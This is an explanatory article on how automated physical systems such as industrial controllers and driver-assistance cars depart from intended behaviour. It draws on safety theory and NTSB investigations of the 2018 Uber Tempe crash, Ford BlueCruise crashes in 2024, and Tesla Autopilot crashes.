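# Unexpected behaviour of automation in the physical world: vehicle crashes, aircraft accidents and cyberattacks

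## How automated physical systems work and how they depart from what was intended

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software reads sensors and moves physical equipment in a continuous loop. Examples include cars that steer themselves, airliners, waterworks, chemical plants and the switches of an electricity grid. People who run industrial plants often use the term "operational technology" for much the same thing. These systems sometimes do things that neither their makers nor their operators wanted. This can happen because a part broke, a designer overlooked a situation, or an intruder altered the program or its data.

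### The control loop

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the basic control loop in its 2023 guide to securing operational technology. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with its set points, the target values someone has chosen, and sends a command to an actuator such as a valve, a motor or a switch. The actuator changes the process, the sensor measures it again, and the loop repeats. Each cycle takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

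For example, a pump might raise the water level in a tank by 5 cm a minute. The tank's rim is at 5 m. The pump should start when the level falls below 2 m and stop when it reaches 4 m, so a normal fill takes 40 minutes and ends 1 m below the rim.

The controller at a site like this is typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs pumps, valves, motors or switches and that engineers can reprogram. Staff monitor and control the process through an operator display, called a human-machine interface (HMI). Where equipment is spread across a region, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects the readings in a control room. In one of NIST's example layouts, the control centre collects data from its sites at intervals such as 5 or 60 seconds. In a minute's delay, the tank's water level changes by 5 cm. A car on a motorway travels about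 30 metres in one second, so its human supervisor has far less time to react.

Dangerous processes often also have a safety system, which is separate equipment or logic used only to bring the process to a safe state when it passes its limits. On the tank, this could be a float switch at 4.5 m that cuts the pump's power without going through the controller. According to NIST, engineers traditionally kept safety systems physically and logically separate from the main controls, so that a failure of those controls could not disable them. Some newer designs let the two systems communicate or put both in one device, which gives operators more information but reduces the separation.

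### Intended, specified and actual behaviour

Intended behaviour is what the designers, the operators and the public want the system to do, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Specified behaviour is what the system should do according to its written requirements and code. Actual behaviour is what it does in the world, as shown by logs, recordings and physical evidence. People want the tank to keep the taps running without flooding or hurting anyone, but its specification consists of two numbers.

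Suppose the level stands at 2 m and the sensor sticks at 1.5 m. The controller starts the pump, correctly given its reading, and never stops it. After 40 minutes the water passes 4 m, and after 60 it runs over the rim. The code can act only on the reading, although the requirement was about the water itself. A simple extra rule would have caught the fault, but somebody has to imagine a stuck sensor before writing it. Ten minutes of pumping should raise the level by 50 cm, so if the reading has not moved, either the sensor or the pump is faulty, and the controller should stop pumping and sound an alarm.

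An automated system can do the wrong thing even when every part works and it follows its specification exactly. Suppose cleaners drain the tank, shut the drain valve and climb in. The sensor reads zero, which is below 2 m, so the pump starts. Ten minutes later the cleaners are standing in half a metre of water, because nobody wrote a rule against pumping while the hatch is open.

*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, a 2004 paper by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, retells an accident at a chemical reactor in England that Trevor Kletz had described in 1982. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. It did so when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on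 oil. By then it had already let in catalyst but had only just begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted and the contents escaped into the air.

The plant needed a rule that the water valve must always open before the catalyst valve. No component had failed, so more reliable parts would not have helped, and neither would a second computer running the same program.

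### Accidents and attacks

An intruder changes the stop level in the tank's controller from 4 m to 6 m. The tank's rim is at 5 m, so the water can never reach the new stop level. Starting from 2 m, the tank overflows in 60 minutes, as it did with the stuck sensor. This time the sensor is accurate, and the controller follows a specification that its owners did not choose.

An operator watching the display would see the level climb past 4 m and could switch the pump off. A frozen display alone would not cause a spill, because the controller takes its reading from the sensor, not the screen. But if the display is frozen at 3 m while the stop level is set to 6 m, the operator has no obvious reason to step in. A very alert operator might still notice that the displayed level has not changed after ten minutes of pumping. The float switch at 4.5 m does not depend on an operator. It cuts the pump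 after 50 minutes whether the sensor is stuck or the stop level has been altered, provided the intruder cannot reach the switch too, but it does not protect the cleaners.

In an attack, unlike an accident, somebody causes the departure deliberately, which changes the chance that several parts fail together. Engineers guard against random faults by duplicating parts. If each of two sensors fails on one day in a thousand, and the failures are unconnected, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days. An intruder who can falsify one reading may well be able to falsify the other, in which case the one-in-a-million estimate does not hold. NIST warns that redundancy may not be a sufficient countermeasure against a malicious attack. An attacker can also pick the worst moment, hide the result from the operators and come back after the repair.

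Redundancy can cause problems even without an attacker. Leveson cites the flight tests of a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its computer control system. All the software problems found in the tests came from the code that managed the redundancy, while the simpler control software worked perfectly.

Still, accidents and attacks break the same assumptions: that the sensor reading matches the water level, that the controller's program is adequate and is the one its engineers meant to install, and that someone is watching an accurate screen with time to act. For this reason, Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, uses one method of hazard analysis for both. The analyst looks for ways the system could reach a dangerous state, including through deliberate attack. This seems right for designing a tank, but it is less helpful for estimating how likely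 the tank is to overflow, because an attacker's choices do not follow a failure rate.

### Supervising automation

SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, defines six levels by how driving is divided between the human and the car. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. A Level 1 feature either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 feature does both while the human supervises throughout, which is also known as partial automation. At Levels 3 to 5 an automated driving system does all the driving within its operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its developer designed it. These three levels differ in the fallback, which is what the system does, or who takes over, when normal operation is no longer possible. At Level 3 a human must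 take over on request. At Level 4 the system needs no human to take over, and at Level 5 it can also drive anywhere. Queensland Government's *Journey to driverless cars* gives a "traffic jam chauffeur" as an example of Level 3 and a local driverless taxi as an example of Level 4.

The levels describe the roles that the design assigns, which SAE explicitly distinguishes from actual performance. A driver who has stopped watching the road still has the role of driver. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* calls a stated level and operating domain the developer's promise to the public about what the feature can do. At Level 2 the design also relies on the driver to watch the road, and the label is not evidence that drivers do so. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tells the public that even the highest level of automation on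 sale to consumers requires a driver's undivided attention.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied process plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that designers regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators usually have to watch the automation and take over when it fails, a task Bainbridge thought close to impossible.

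Operators do badly at both monitoring an automated process and taking over from it. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skill at controlling the plant fades without use, so someone who was an experienced operator a few years ago may now handle it like a beginner. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel. Emergencies leave no time for this, and they require more skill than ordinary running does.

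She also saw that good automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. If the tank leaks slowly, the controller runs the pump more often and keeps the level between 2 m and 4 m. The display looks normal until the tank leaks faster than the pump can refill it. She advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously." She would not rely on a person to handle a failure that unfolds within seconds. The automatic response must be reliable, she argued, and if it cannot be, nobody should build a process whose failure would have unacceptable consequences.

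*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument with hardly any numbers, and Bainbridge admits that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish it. The half-hour limit on attention comes from people watching displays on which little happens. Supervising a car may be similar on a motorway where it has coped without trouble for months, but it is not much like that on a busy street.

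### Accidents as inadequate control

Unlike Bainbridge, who starts from the person at the display, Leveson starts from the whole control loop. She argues that an accident happens when nothing in the system adequately enforces the constraints that keep it safe, whether or not anything has failed. Traditional safety engineering instead treats an accident as a chain of failures, to be prevented with more reliable parts or with barriers between one failure and the next. Drawing on systems theory, Leveson says that any controller needs a goal, a means of acting on the process, a model of the process, and a way to find out the state of the process.

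The tank's failures fit this list fairly well. The intruder corrupted the controller's goal. The stuck sensor kept the controller from measuring the water level, and the frozen display kept the operator from seeing it. In the cleaners' case, the controller's model was incomplete because it included the water level but not people. A human supervisor also needs a second model, of how the automation behaves, and Leveson cites surveys in which many operators lacked one. Displays can also mislead operators. In several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators had commanded a valve to move and the panel indicated that it had, but the designers had wired the indicator to show only that power had reached the valve.

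Her model also treats managers and regulators as controllers. The feedback they receive, such as audits and incident reports, can be missing or late, like feedback from a sensor.

In her 2026 paper, Leveson argues that most losses involving software come from errors in the requirements, meaning that the software does what its developers intended but this behaviour is unsafe in the system around it. She supports her method of analysing designs with a 2022 comparison at a fertiliser plant. An experienced team had examined the design with HAZOP, the process industry's usual technique, which looks for deviations from normal operation. The team recommended 436 actions but missed the need for an automatic valve cutoff. The lack of one later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, with less than half the people and less than half the time, used Leveson's method and found the problem without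 knowing about the fire. The comparison covers only one plant, and Leveson is reporting on a method she invented. She says that scientific comparisons are only beginning.

Almost any accident can also be called inadequate control after the fact. The theory is useful when it identifies a specific missing constraint that someone could have found beforehand, as with the two valves in the English reactor.

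### Kinds of evidence

The fullest accounts for transport in the United States come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents in other modes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), it determines the facts, conditions and circumstances of an accident, then one or more probable causes, and issues safety recommendations. Manufacturers and operators commonly take part and provide information, but under NTSB (2024) guidance only the board analyses the evidence and determines the cause. Its investigations are not meant to determine liability or blame, according to the rule's text in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, so a finding of "probable cause" is not a verdict on either.

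A probable cause is also not the only defensible explanation of an accident. Leveson gives seven explanations for one wrong navigation entry that preceded the 1995 crash of an airliner near Cali, Colombia. They range from pilot error to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases, and each fits the facts. Full investigations are also rare. In April 2026, the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed two completed investigations and two under way.

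Companies' filings with regulators cover far more events, but in far less depth. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, in force since 2021, requires named companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or a Level 2 feature was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) describes it as the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. Companies must file whether or not they have verified the information, and one crash can appear in several reports. They can ask NHTSA to withhold three of the details outsiders would most like to know: the software version, the narrative and whether the car was inside its operating domain. The order does not collect mileage, so crash rates cannot be calculated from the reports alone. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically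 will also learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers to call, so its safety record may look worse. Recall filings are narrower but often more informative about the fault. In a software recall, a manufacturer formally declares a safety defect to NHTSA and fixes it with an update.

Much of the public record on cyberattacks consists of security advisories that government agencies write so that other operators can protect themselves quickly. The advisories are good evidence of what kind of equipment an intruder reached and which defences were missing. But they often leave out the victim's name and the physical consequences, and when an agency attributes an attack to a state, readers usually cannot check the intelligence behind the claim.

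Companies hold the most detailed records, the sensor logs and video from the machine itself, and they choose what to publish. A company report can establish what the software computed from one second to the next, but it is hard to tell whether the report omits something important until an investigator or a court obtains the full record.

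## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber Advanced Technologies Group test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system still under development. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's logs and video, which Uber gave to investigators.

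### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route, and the automated driving system had been in control for about 19 minutes. The car was travelling in the right-hand lane at just under the 45 mph (72 km/h) limit. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg was crossing from the central median on the car's left, 380 feet (116 m) from the nearest crosswalk.

The car had radar, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. The software used data from these sensors to classify each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted its path.

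| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | – | – | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path | Radar first detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | Lidar first detects her |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | |
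| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible; one-second delay begins |
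| About 1 | – | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ends; alert sounds; software plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel and takes control |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already slowed by a few miles per hour, but only because the software was preparing to turn right at the next junction.

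### Why the software predicted the wrong path

The software predicted an object's movement using the object's goal and tracking history. The goal depended on how the software had classified the object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would keep moving along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. The tracking history was the list of places where the sensors had already detected the object.

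Whenever the classification changed, the software treated Herzberg as a new object with no earlier positions. At 4.2 seconds before impact, it reclassified her as a vehicle and predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds, it had recorded enough positions under that label to predict that she would travel along the left lane, as a car would. Then the label changed again, and the software stopped using those positions. Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane the whole time, but the software never tracked her under one label for long enough to predict that.

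Herzberg was not near a crosswalk, which made the problem worse. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. It could still predict from their measured speed that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports instead that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. The NTSB is not entirely consistent about this, but according to its analysis, the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks and only failed to assign them the goal of crossing.

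Uber expected people to cross mid-block. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber also trained its operators for this with motorised dummies on a closed course.

### The one-second delay

The software defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s², about 0.71 g, or changing the braking force faster than a set limit. When it detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". Uber added the delay because it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During that second, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, and the operator could take over. No alert sounded when the delay began, so an operator who had not already noticed the hazard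 had no reason to act.

The car was travelling at 43.2 mph when the delay began and 40.5 mph when it ended. At the average of those speeds, about 18.7 metres per second, it covered roughly 19 metres (61 feet) during the delay, which left it less than 4 metres from Herzberg.

The rules for what the car did next also prevented it from braking hard. It would brake at up to 7 m/s² only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

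Removing the delay alone would not have made the car much slower at impact. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Stopping in that distance would have taken immediate braking of about 8.4 m/s², which was more than Uber allowed but less than the 9 m/s² that police found the car could average on that road. Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second. By a rough calculation, with no delay but both limits in place, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. After the crash Uber raised this second limit to 20 m/s² per second, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. To avoid hitting her, the software needed to recognise the danger earlier.

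### The factory emergency braking

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Fortune (2018) reported the preliminary explanation that Uber disabled the braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The NTSB's final report gives two technical reasons. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands from the two systems.

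Volvo simulated the crash with its own systems switched on, varying Herzberg's speed and angle across 20 runs. In 17 of them, the emergency braking avoided her because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo rated its pedestrian braking only up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when the brakes would have come on. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provides better evidence. It used the same model of car at the same speed, with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

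### The operator

Vasquez was supposed to watch the road, keep her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She had completed three weeks of training and supervised the car on this route 73 times. Video from inside the car shows her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap before the crash. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

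Streaming records show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators log unusual events, but its data show no interaction at that time. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee, while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. In all these accounts she was looking away from the road.

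An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet (74 m) from the crash site. Herzberg was then within a driver's normal field of view, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and respond. In a night-time test, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 m), though the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

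When Vasquez began her training, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other, in the passenger seat, logged events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 Uber combined the two jobs. A tablet had made logging simpler, and with one person per car the company could run more cars. But the remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice a hazard or object to phone use.

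Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

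### Which failure mattered most?

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it usually works. The board attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine.

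The car's sensors detected Herzberg from about 350 feet (107 m), but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Misclassification is to be expected in a system under development. It did so much harm here because the software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. If it had kept them, it could have predicted her path even with the wrong label.

IEEE Spectrum describes "a cascade of poor design decisions", which fits the car's behaviour well. As in the English chemical reactor that Leveson described, no component failed, and the software did what its specification required. But Uber's engineers did not expect the software to handle every emergency. They relied on a human operator to step in, so safety depended on how well that person watched the road.

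Vasquez failed at that job. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. Two to four seconds is short, but not instant. It was harder to stay attentive, shift after shift, on a route the car usually handled well. Bainbridge considered that kind of monitoring close to impossible. Streaming a television programme goes well beyond a lapse in attention, but Uber had already caught 18 other operators using their phones and should have expected that another one would.

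"Safety culture" is harder to test, because almost any company can look careless after a fatal crash, but the evidence here is fairly specific. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager without experience in safety management. The company turned off the Volvo systems because of radar interference, limited emergency braking because of false alarms, and removed the second operator because of the simpler tablet. Together, those decisions left one person, whom nobody was checking, as the only real protection. This explains better than any single design flaw why a serious crash was likely. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote that the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place."

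### Uber's changes and the criminal case

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It made these changes:

- The software kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block.
- Uber removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash.
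- Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stayed on. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command would take priority.
- Two people rode in each car, and a camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

Uber reran the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, on a case its engineers already knew. Uber also reported that removing the delay did not increase false alarms, though only at speeds of up to 25 mph. In 2020 it announced the sale of the self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

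The NTSB asked NHTSA to require companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and to evaluate each assessment. The assessments were voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had submitted one, while California alone had issued 62 permits for testing with an operator on board.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. In March 2019 a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and asked police to investigate Vasquez further, Fortune (2019) reported. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car alone. The prosecutor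 replied that she had "one job and one job only", NHPR reported.

### Avride's test cars, 2026

Companies still put trained operators in test cars. In Texas, the developer Avride runs some of its automated cars on Uber's ride-hailing platform, with an operator in the driver's seat. On 6 May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes of Avride cars in Dallas and Austin. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), an operator was supervising the car in every crash. The cars changed lanes into other vehicles or into their path, failed to slow for traffic ahead, and struck stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The crashes caused property damage and one alleged minor injury.

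In August Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), refers to 21 incidents reported between December 2025 and April 2026 and does not explain why this number differs from NHTSA's count. Avride said its software could make inaccurate sideways movements "with high confidence", steering towards a vehicle in the next lane with too little warning for the operator to intervene.

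If that is right, even an operator watching the road could not have prevented some of these crashes. In Tempe, an attentive operator would have had a few seconds to act. But the recall covers only sideways movements, so it does not explain why operators failed to prevent the collisions with stationary objects or with slow or stopped vehicles ahead, which an attentive person might have seen coming. Neither document describes what the operators were doing. Both also omit how far the cars had driven and how often operators took over successfully, so they cannot show whether Avride's operators did better on average than Uber's.

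Avride said it had fixed the fault through software updates that reached all its cars by 27 April, before NHTSA opened its investigation. These updates restricted sideways movements and blocked lane changes when the software detected a possible conflict. A further update, which Avride was still installing in August, warns the operator of a possible collision. A crash report submitted in June, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), describes another collision during a lane change with an operator on board. The car's software version appears later than the one Avride said had completed the fix, but the report does not establish who was at fault.

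## Driver assistance and inattentive drivers: Tesla Autopilot and Ford BlueCruise

Uber and Avride paid trained operators to watch their test cars, but with partial automation the customer does that job. The NTSB's fullest account of how a customer's supervision can fail is *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), which uses the cars' own records to reconstruct two crashes eight days apart in 2024. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, hit a stationary vehicle on a highway at night.

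### San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024

BlueCruise combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. On highways that Ford has mapped and approved, drivers can take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph. A camera on the steering column tracks their eyes and triggers an alert if they look away for five seconds.

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E was travelling along Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), slightly above the 70 mph limit. It ran into a Honda CR-V standing in the centre lane and killed the Honda's driver. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in clear view from 1,300 feet (396 m) away, or about 12 seconds at that speed. The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The driver of a car further ahead had noticed the Honda in time to change lanes.

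He had been following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen for a total of 4 seconds, with three glances at the road lasting 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He had received alerts to look up 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact. The NTSB calculated that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away. The monitoring software still rated him attentive throughout the last five seconds, because even a 0.2-second look at the road reset its timer.

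Police found no sign that he had been drinking. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.326 g/dL, about four times the legal limit in Texas. Alcohol may be why his car was stopped in the lane, but investigators could not establish the reason.

The second crash happened at 3:16 am on 3 March, in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph, where the limit was 45. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra's driver, who was getting out.

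The NTSB estimated the 23-year-old Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, and a laboratory also found cannabis in her blood. The camera recorded her eyes pointing at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the impact, and the software rated her attentive with high confidence. A still image from two seconds before the impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

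Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away before impact in either crash. The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of both, and linked it to distraction and overreliance on the automation. For the Philadelphia crash, it also cited alcohol impairment, possibly made worse by cannabis.

The San Antonio crash is better evidence about automation than the Philadelphia one, because the driver showed no sign of drinking, knew the car and had plenty of time to react. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and doing 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, and might well have crashed without any automation. Another car, which swerved around the stopped vehicles moments before the crash, may also have hidden them from her for part of her approach.

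Ford's design allowed the speeding, though. BlueCruise can adjust its speed to the posted limit, but drivers can leave that function off, and the NTSB inferred from the car's speed that this driver had done so. Even with it on, she could have set the car to travel at 65 mph, because Ford lets drivers set a speed up to 20 mph over the limit.

### Why the cars did not brake

Two functions in the Mach-E could have applied the brakes. One was the adaptive cruise control, but Ford programmed it not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, and both cars were going faster than that. A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never detected it moving.

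Ford made this choice to avoid false alarms. A sign, an overpass or a bridge support can look like a stopped car to the sensors, especially at the long distances that matter at high speed. A car that brakes suddenly for a bridge may cause a crash behind it. Uber had a similar worry when it added its one-second delay. Ford's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but it did not mention the 65 mph rule.

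The other function was automatic emergency braking, which has no such cut-off for vehicles. It brakes only if the combined radar and camera data reach confidence level 5 on a scale of 0 to 5. Radar is good at measuring the speed of moving objects but can mistake fixed structures for obstacles, so manufacturers are reluctant to have cars brake on radar data alone. Darkness makes it harder for the camera to confirm what the radar has detected.

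The Philadelphia car's records show that two seconds before the impact, its software was tracking the car that had swerved away. It registered the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, 49 feet (15 m) ahead, with a confidence of 0. It requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help. In San Antonio, the module that stores this information failed to record the crash, so nobody knows what that car's sensors detected.

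The San Antonio car's speed gives an idea of how early the software would have had to act:

- At 74.7 mph, the car covers 33.4 metres per second.
- On a dry road it can brake at about 1 g, or 9.8 m/s². The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration: 33.4² ÷ (2 × 9.8), or about 57 metres.
- The brakes take about 0.2 seconds to reach full force, which adds roughly 7 metres.

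The total is 64 metres (about 210 feet), so the software would have had to start braking 1.9 seconds before the impact. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have needed about 114 metres, which is still less than a third of the distance from which the Honda was visible. In Philadelphia, full braking from the moment the software registered the Elantra would have cut the speed by only about 5 mph.

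Braking can save lives even when it starts too late to prevent a crash. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph that starts braking 146 feet (45 m) from a stationary vehicle hits it at about 39 mph. According to a study of US crashes that the board cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph.

Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake for it in these conditions. Safety tests at the time did not require this either. The US government's rating programme tested emergency braking against a stopped car at no more than 25 mph, and Europe's went up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in both. A US standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 requires them to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62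 mph, including at night, and to at least start braking at up to 90 mph. Above 62 mph, the standard does not specify how much cars must slow down.

### Three earlier Tesla crashes

The NTSB had already investigated several fatal crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation. The first was in Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a highway with side-road junctions when a lorry turned across its path. The car did not brake and passed under the trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla had not designed Autopilot to detect traffic crossing from the side.

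A very similar crash killed a Model 3 driver in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. He had switched Autopilot on about ten seconds earlier, and the car again did not brake before hitting the side of a lorry crossing the highway.

In March 2018, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the highway and an exit ramp. No longer following another car, the Model X sped up towards the cruising speed its driver had set and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, who had been playing a game on his phone, died.

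At Williston and Delray Beach, Autopilot was in use on highways that lorries could cross, which it was not designed for. Tesla told owners in the manual not to use it on such roads, but the software allowed it. After Williston, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to prevent their systems from operating in unsuitable conditions, and to find a better way to check drivers' attention than sensing their hands on the wheel. By 2026 it had rated five of the six responses on attention as acceptable.

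After the Mountain View crash, the board asked NHTSA to examine Autopilot for safety defects. It also asked NHTSA and SAE, the engineering society that defines the automation levels, to write performance standards for driver monitoring. SAE never replied, and NHTSA was still doing research when the board closed those recommendations in 2026.

### How inattentive drivers pass the checks

The Teslas in these crashes checked whether drivers were paying attention by measuring the twisting force on the steering wheel. A driver can pass this check by tugging the wheel occasionally while looking at a phone, or by hanging a weight on it. The Williston driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes of his last trip, and the NTSB reports that the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time.

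A camera comes closer to measuring attention, but it still detects only where the driver's eyes are pointing. In the San Antonio crash, brief glances kept the driver within the system's rules. After the Philadelphia crash, investigators sat a volunteer in another Mach-E, in the same position as the driver, and had him look at a phone held above the steering wheel. The software consistently recorded him as looking at the road, because the camera faces the driver from the steering column and cannot see an object between the wheel and the windscreen.

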